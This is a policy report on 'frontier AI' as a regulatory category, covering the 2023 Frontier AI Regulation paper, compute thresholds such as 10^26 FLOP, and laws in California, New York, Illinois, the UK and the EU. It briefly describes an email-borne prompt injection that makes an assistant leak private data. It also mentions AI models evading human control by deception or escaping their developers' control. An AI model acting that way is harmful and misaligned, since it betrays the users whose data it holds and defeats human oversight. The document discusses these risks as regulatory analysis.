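# "Frontier AI" as a Regulatory Category: Targeting Only the Most Capable Models

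## What the 2023 paper proposed and why

"Frontier AI" is a loose name for the most capable AI models of the day. Since 2023 it has also been a regulatory category, and developers of models in it have duties that other AI developers do not. The European Union and three US states now have laws based on some version of this category. The reasoning is that a handful of very large models might cause harm on a scale that most AI cannot, so governments should watch the few companies that build them especially closely. A white paper from July 2023 made the main early case for this, and its authors were fairly open about what they had not worked out.

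### Foundation models and training compute

The paper concerns foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which people can adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the usual example. A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This training produces a model that can translate, write programs, answer questions and do much else, even though the developer did not aim at each of these abilities separately.

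Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example: one Nvidia A100 processor, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate about 10,000 of them would need a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the number that recurs throughout this subject. (In practice they would need longer, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.)

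Regulators are interested in compute because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its error on the training objective) falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. The model's capabilities are harder to predict, and much of the 2023 paper's argument depends on this difference.

### The definition, clause by clause

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had 24 authors from policy institutes, universities, a law firm and AI companies. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, companies the proposal would regulate. The paper came out on 6 July 2023 with a note that authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim, and the text records disagreement among the authors in a few places.

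Many existing or proposed AI rules at the time applied to the use of AI in particular settings, such as law enforcement or safety-critical infrastructure. The 2023 paper treated such rules as valuable and did not seek to replace them, but argued that they left some users uncovered. A sectoral rule covers identifiable users in that sector, whereas a general model offered to the public is also available to criminals and hostile governments, whom no sectoral regulator supervises.

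"Frontier AI Regulation" defined a class of models instead of a class of uses. A frontier AI model is a very capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that would put the public at risk of severe harm. Examples of these capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing personalised disinformation with hardly any instruction from a user, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception. Severe harm means significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could already do without it. The paper said it was unclear exactly where the line falls.

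The word "could" is the most important part of the definition because many of the proposed duties begin before anyone knows what a model can do. A definition that required proof of danger would apply too late to trigger them. In mid-2023 the authors did not think that any deployed foundation model had capabilities of the required severity, so by their own account the category had no confirmed members. They asked regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify.

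The word "foundation" in the definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. The paper's example is a drug-discovery system that researchers directed to look for maximally toxic molecules. It returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper leaves such tools to more targeted law because their developers intend the harm or can at least foresee it, which makes liability much easier to establish, whereas the developer of a foundation model may be unaware of the danger. However, a foundation model does count as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) to become severely dangerous in a single field.

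"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" avoided the term "general-purpose AI", which the EU's draft AI Act already used, because its intended category was narrower. It covered only general models whose capabilities are relatively advanced and novel.

The word "frontier" is still ambiguous, as Toner and Fist explained in *Regulating the AI Frontier* in October 2023. It can mean models at or beyond the cutting edge, or any model above some level of risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines it by risk, so, oddly, a model could fall years behind the state of the art and still be "frontier". Toner and Fist thought the cutting-edge meaning was more workable for regulation, although Fist was one of the earlier paper's 24 authors.

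### Three problems that carry the argument

"Frontier AI Regulation" bases its case for singling these models out on three problems: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

Unexpected capabilities come first because the rest of the argument depends on them. Loss falls smoothly with scale, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, had seemed to appear abruptly in larger models. Users can also discover capabilities after release. They found, for example, that asking a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems, without any change to the model. Fine-tuning and access to outside tools can have similar effects. Since a foundation model might be good at an almost unlimited range of tasks, nobody can test it on all of them.

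Deployment safety is the problem of stopping a released model from doing harm once its developer knows or suspects what it can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker writes to someone whose email assistant is built on a language model. The message looks harmless to the recipient but contains text the model treats as an instruction to pass on the recipient's private data. Misuse is also hard to prevent because the same request can be innocent or malicious depending on facts the developer never sees.

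Models can proliferate because they cost far less to run than to create. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A model can spread when its developer publishes it, a competitor reproduces it, or someone steals it. This can happen quickly. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights (the trained parameters) only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms. Reproduction is slower, commonly taking one to two years after a result is announced, according to the paper.

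*Frontier AI Regulation* argues that three problems occur together. A company may release a model without knowing that it is dangerous, its safeguards may not cover the danger, and by the time anyone notices, it may be impossible to recall every copy. Any one of these problems might be manageable alone. If developers could foresee what their models would do, they could block dangerous uses in advance; if safeguards were reliable, an undiscovered capability would matter less; and if copies could not spread, a developer could withdraw or repair a dangerous model. When all three occur together, rules that apply only once a product causes harm in some sector can do little. The paper therefore concludes that duties should fall on the developer and begin before release, and in some respects during training, since someone could steal a model before any customer has seen it.

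### Are sudden capabilities real?

When the paper appeared, researchers were already disputing the claim that models gain skills abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues had called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which meant nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers measure performance.

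Schaeffer and colleagues argue that sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored. If a correct answer needs L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the grader accepts only perfect answers, the score is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, scaling that raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the share of perfect answers from about 8% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls gradually from 2 to 0.5. They found that over 92% of the hand-annotated emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored one model family with a continuous metric, the jumps disappeared.

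Anderljung and colleagues answered in an appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They also doubted that a smooth substitute helps with forecasting, because someone has to choose it beforehand. A wrong sum, for example, could be judged "less wrong" because it is numerically close or because it results from a single mistaken step. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. The token count shows one small error, but the answer is off by 7,000.

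Later research has not settled the matter. The survey by Berti and colleagues covers work in which jumps persist under continuous metrics, but also a study of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. A 2026 experiment in the same survey could help reconcile some of these findings. Researchers trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the probability of success rose smoothly even though each run looked like a jump.

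For regulation, whether a capability can be predicted probably matters more than how sharply it improves, because even gradual improvement is a surprise if nobody knew which curve to watch. On predictability, the evidence favours the 2023 paper. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and reports that better metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews research finding that accuracy often follows a simple law in training compute under controlled conditions, but notes that further training after the main run makes models of similar compute differ widely.

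### Standards, visibility and compliance

The paper proposes three building blocks for a regulatory regime. The first is a process for writing safety standards, involving AI developers, academics and civil society, because standards for the most advanced models barely existed in 2023. The second is a way for regulators to learn what developers are doing, through disclosure requirements, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make developers comply. The options range from voluntary certification, which the authors expected to be insufficient, through a supervisory authority with power to investigate and fine, to licensing.

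Licensing was the most contentious proposal. "Frontier AI Regulation" supports it only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Requiring licences for the systems of 2023, it says, could have created burdens out of proportion to the risk. A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval. A licence to develop is less usual, but the paper cites as precedents the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the US registration scheme for people who hold dangerous pathogens. It also says regulators should first have technical expertise, and warns that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. The paper lists among its risks that regulation can entrench large companies, a charge critics would press later.

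The initial safety standards say what developers would actually have to do:

- assess a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends;
- give outside experts enough access and time to test it;
- follow a set protocol that ties the manner of release to the assessed risk;
- keep watching after release and reassess, for instance with a lighter check every three months.

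In the protocol's examples, a chatbot that can handle school biology needs no special restriction. An assistant that helps design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released with customer identity checks and close monitoring. One that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer should consider deleting it. The authors thought most of these standards would also suit ordinary foundation models. For frontier models, they suggested stricter ones, such as avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next.

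### Appendix A and the 10^26 figure

These rules can work only if a developer can tell whether a planned model falls under them, and the paper acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. Appendix A looks for a better one. A legal definition should be neither over-inclusive, catching models that need no regulation, nor under-inclusive, missing models that do. It should also be applicable before training starts, which is difficult because dangerous capabilities can be observed only afterwards. The appendix therefore considers data, algorithms and compute, which a developer knows about in advance.

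A compute threshold is the simplest option. Any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, would count as potentially dangerous. The test is objective, developers can apply it before training begins, and anyone who can afford that much compute can presumably afford to comply. Its weakness is that algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year, and increasingly dangerous models can fall below the threshold. One developer could also publish a model just below the threshold, and another could then train it further. To address this, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested minimal requirements on the open release of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold.

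A formula could instead lower the threshold over time as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as US law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation.

The remaining option replaces the number with a comparison. Regulators would identify the most capable models already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and the rules would apply only to models expected to outperform them. This threshold would change as evidence comes in. However, it is hard to predict which models will outperform the known safe ones, because a new model with a better algorithm might do so with less compute and less data. A regulator would need sensitive technical information to judge.

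The appendix uses the figure of 10^26 in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is as a trigger, which covers everything above the line. Later the appendix suggests it as an initial blanket exemption, which excludes everything below the line and leaves open what happens above it. The exemption was meant to spare small and academic developers, since a run of that size would then have cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone. Algorithmic progress undermines the exemption more than the trigger, because the exemption assumes that nothing below the line has a reasonable probability of being dangerous, and that assumption becomes harder to defend every year.

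A footnote in the main text explains the figure of 10^26 FLOP by noting that it was perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model, according to estimates at the time. The paper does not derive the figure from a level of danger. Less than four months later, President Biden's executive order on AI adopted the same figure for its reporting rules. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes this as the first live example of a compute threshold.

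The authors found none of the approaches fully satisfying and made no definite recommendation. Some authors would have dropped the reference to danger and defined frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities. A regulator might approximate this as using more training compute than any deployed system. This definition would avoid an initial judgement about danger, but it would also cover novel models that turn out to be harmless.

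They also noted that their proposal assumes highly capable models will continue to require large amounts of resources to develop. If millions of actors could build such models, they wrote, the best approach might change significantly, with more effort going into regulating use and defending against misuse.

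## How the UK, the US and the EU adopted the category

Anderljung and colleagues had offered several ways to define the category and recommended none of them, so governments chose their own. The UK compared models with the most capable ones of the day and set no numerical threshold. The US used a fixed amount of training compute. The EU defined its category by comparison, but presumed that models trained with more than a set amount of compute belonged to it. Each approach resembles an option in the 2023 paper's appendix, but that resemblance is most of the evidence that the paper influenced them. The legal texts do not cite the paper, and legal texts seldom cite papers, so any influence has to be inferred from their wording and from what legislators said about their sources.

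| Instrument | Models covered | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Bletchley definition (2023), Seoul commitments (2024) | Match or exceed the most advanced models | Safety frameworks | Voluntary; no statute |
| US: Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 FLOP; over 10^23 for mainly biological-sequence data | Reports to federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California: SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, limits on release | Vetoed |
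| California: SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 FLOP; stricter tier above $500 million revenue | Published framework, transparency and incident reports | In force |
| New York: RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus filed disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 (2026) | As SB 53 | As New York, plus yearly outside audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
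| US House: Great American AI Act draft, FRONTIER Act (2026) | Draft: over 10^26 FLOP | FRONTIER Act: transparency reports, audits | Not law |
| EU: AI Act (2024) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | In force |

### The United Kingdom

In 2023 the British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce to build the state's expertise on advanced AI, and that September renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November the government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration. It identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the day's most advanced models.

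This definition uses "frontier" to mean cutting-edge, as Toner and Fist preferred, whereas the 2023 paper had defined the word by risk. The declaration also covered narrow systems with comparable harmful capabilities, which the paper had left to other law. Its wording is closer to that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum described frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The paper may have helped to make the term familiar in London, but the British definition probably draws more on the Forum's.

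A definition that compares models with one another does not go out of date. However, developers cannot use it to determine in advance whether a planned model will qualify, and last year's leading model drops out of the category even if it is dangerous. These problems hardly mattered for the Bletchley Declaration, because it imposed no duties on anyone.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, kept the definition. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no regulator could penalise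 a breach.

Britain has not gone much further in law. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it tests models that companies agree to provide. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models, but it later postponed the legislation. In August 2026, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, listed three US states and the EU as the jurisdictions with statutes on such models.

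### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model", with a definition much like the 2023 paper's. It covered models that were trained on broad data and that performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

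Companies could not have applied that definition with confidence, so until the Commerce Department wrote a more technical one, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who owned the weights and how they were protected, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not prevent developers from releasing a model.

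For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A specialised biology model can be worrying at a size that would be unremarkable for a chatbot, and the lower threshold was a simple way to include such models. The state laws that followed dropped it and cover only models trained on broad data.

According to the Center for Data Innovation, Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before. If that date is right, the general threshold never covered a released model while the order was in force, although it did apply to companies that were planning or carrying out larger training runs.

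The timing and the similar definition suggest that the figure may have come from the paper, but 10^26 was also the obvious round number for anyone who wanted a threshold just above the largest known training runs. The order's own influence is easier to trace, because all three state statutes repeat its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill's text, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), repeats the federal order's technical description of a large computing cluster. But its main test covered a model if both its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning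 took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, so the cost condition would have exempted larger and larger training runs. The agency could not have corrected this by lowering the compute figure, because a model had to meet both conditions to be covered. The 2023 paper had raised the opposite concern, that a fixed threshold could become too high.

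Before training a model, a developer needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm, and it required a yearly outside audit.

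Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) framed the question as whether to regulate by the cost and computation behind a model or by the system's actual risks. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system, and so applied stringent standards to even its most basic functions.

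The first complaint is that the compute threshold misses dangerous models, and the second is that it burdens harmless uses. The second is somewhat at odds with the reasoning behind the category, since a developer can't know in advance how people will use a general model. The first is harder to dismiss, and lowering the threshold would not fully answer it. Newsom remained open to state regulation, saying that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence.

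### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics, which reported in June 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis of Wiener's second bill, the group considered any single threshold inadequate. It pointed to the EU's list of alternative criteria and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value. The analysis lists SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the group's report as the bill's inspirations. It does not list the 2023 paper, so any influence the paper had on SB 53 was probably indirect.

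Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer.

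SB 53 addresses danger in a term separate from this definition, "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 thus separates two things the 2023 paper had combined, using compute to determine who has duties and the definition of catastrophic risk to determine what they have to look for.

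There are two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must:

- publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering such basics as its intended uses and restrictions on use;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
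- refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers.

A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it yearly. The framework describes how the company sets capability thresholds, tests against them, protects its weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. The company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its transparency reports, and it normally sends the state a confidential summary on internal use every three months. These requirements are close to what companies promised at Seoul. The California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but made them mandatory because the developers'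 reporting was uneven.

The act does not require a licence, set a standard for how safe a model must be or prohibit any release. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments removed outside audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies equally to the test he signed into law, since both miss small but dangerous models. But mistakenly covering a harmless model above 10^26 FLOP now matters less, because its developer faces some paperwork rather than a possible ban on release. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation.

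SB 53 has a procedure for updating its definitions, though a weak one. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. Under the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them. The department has to aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. It must also align them with any federal definition that suits the act's purposes.

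Those criteria favour a compute test over a capability test. But the review's stated aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of development, and a fixed compute threshold cannot do that for long. The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a somewhat different law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it combined a similar compute threshold with a $100 million minimum compute cost, and it covered distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs and can inherit much of its ability cheaply. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the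 amendment on 27 March 2026.

The amendment replaced the cost floor and the language on distillation with California's definitions. It also added the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This is true of New York's amended law, which defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's.

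Some differences remain. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a statement disclosing its ownership and contacts, renew that statement every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a registration scheme more than a licence, because approval does not depend on a safety judgement. The regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties in New York could grow without another vote by the legislature.

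Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and restores the independent audit that California had dropped. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audit tests a company against a framework the company wrote itself, a clean report would show that the company followed its framework, but not necessarily that its model is safe.

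Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2026, California's is therefore the only one of the three in force.

### Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked together on a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, called the Great American AI Act, defines a frontier model as California does, so passing it would keep the 10^26 threshold but change who can impose duties based on it. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

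In July a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), took up part of the draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Congress has been slow to act on AI legislation in general. House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two months later, the Governor of California announced proposals for stricter state rules in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and still blamed Washington for failing to create any meaningful oversight.

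### The European Union

The EU's category is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The AI Act places some duties on providers of nearly all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, and further duties only on providers of models in this category.

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Like the British definition, this one is relative, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities.

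Because evaluation takes time and experts can disagree about it, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. A model above California's threshold is automatically a frontier model, but a developer in the EU can try to rebut the presumption. The developer must first notify the Commission, within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. According to the Center for Data Innovation, it must then show that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the category.

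The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider, including the number of parameters, the data, the cost of training, benchmark results and reach. One measure of reach is whether the model has 10,000 registered business users. The US state laws have no equivalent power. A California regulator could not bring a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP under SB 53, even if convinced that it was dangerous.

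Developers of models in the category must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

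Because the Act's definition moves with the leading models while its presumption stays fixed at 10^25 FLOP, more and more models will pass the threshold without coming near the best. Their developers must then either accept the duties or try to rebut the presumption. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete. The Center for Data Innovation, which wants legal definitions to change as the technology does, contrasts this power with California's yearly reassessment.

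As of August 2026, the Commission had kept the threshold at 10^25 and clarified how it applies. Its guidelines of July 2025 explained which compute counts towards the threshold, including compute spent on generating synthetic training data. They also set a rule of thumb that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

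## Whether training compute picks out the right models

The EU's 10^25 presumption and the 10^26 threshold in the three American states both treat training compute as a sign of what a model can do. The 2023 paper listed advantages of compute, such as that it is known before training. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a LawAI paper, adds that compute is fairly easy for regulators to verify. Compute also tracks performance more closely than any other technical input a law could use, and it is hard to manipulate.

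The same paper identifies a weakness in using compute, which is that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. Either link can fail, so a definition based on compute can end up far from its purpose even if its wording stays the same.

### Estimating a model's compute

For a language model, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

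To predict one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would be close in size to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission and either accept the EU's duties or contest them, but California would not class it as a frontier model. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

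For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its main training run comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of even the European threshold. Using the full parameter count would give a figure 18 times too high.

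As training becomes more efficient, models of a given capability can also fall below a fixed compute threshold. Suppose that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 shortly after that. This assumption is realistic. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, though with wide uncertainty.

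Whether a fixed threshold becomes too low or too high therefore depends on what a lawmaker means by "frontier". If the category should contain the best models of the day, 10^26 becomes too low as more developers can afford to cross it. But 10^26 becomes too high for a category of models above some level of danger, because rising efficiency lets developers reach that level with less compute. The evidence suggests that both are happening at once.

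### Too many models above the line

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train published models, had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the American threshold of 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to follow soon. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Epoch has projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The Center objects that this threshold was meant to cover only a handful of systems. If the projection is right, about as many models will exceed the American threshold in 2027 as exceeded the European one in mid-2025.

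A count of models overstates the burden in the United States, though. One company can account for a dozen of those 200 models, and in all three states the strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For such a company, another covered model mostly means another transparency report. Covering too many models matters more in the EU, where the compute threshold is lower, the duties are heavier and no revenue test exempts smaller firms.

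### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms are the simplest way for a capable model to end up below the threshold, as the example of tripling efficiency shows. Anyone who can query a strong model can also save compute through distillation, which trains a new model on the strong model's output. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above writes 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes about 10^23 FLOP. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the large model uses about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to write the training data. Even if a regulator counts both, as the Commission's guidelines on synthetic data suggest it should, the total is about a twentieth of what the large model took to train, and far below 10^25. Testing would be needed to establish how much ability the small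 model inherits, because its compute would be very weak evidence of that. The Center for Data Innovation adds that developers can shrink an existing model directly, by storing its parameters at lower precision (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning).

Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Writing 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as much compute and may allow the model to solve problems it would otherwise fail. None of this compute counts towards a training threshold. SB 53 does count the compute developers use for reinforcement learning, including when they train models to reason well, but it does not distinguish between models by how long they run to produce an answer.

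The most direct evidence of under-inclusion comes from a leading developer. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, though the largest ones may have been above that line. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a frontier model, so on McCandlish's account the law did not require one for most of that year's Claude releases. Anthropic is arguing for a lower threshold, and the disclosure helps its case. But companies seldom publish their training compute and outsiders can only estimate it, so a developer's own statement is probably the best evidence available.

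The disclosure is also relevant to the concern that the threshold will cover too many models. If one of the biggest developers can do most of its work below 10^26, the number of models above the threshold may grow more slowly than Epoch AI projected, and that number will be a poorer guide to how many capable models exist.

### Is compute only a first filter?

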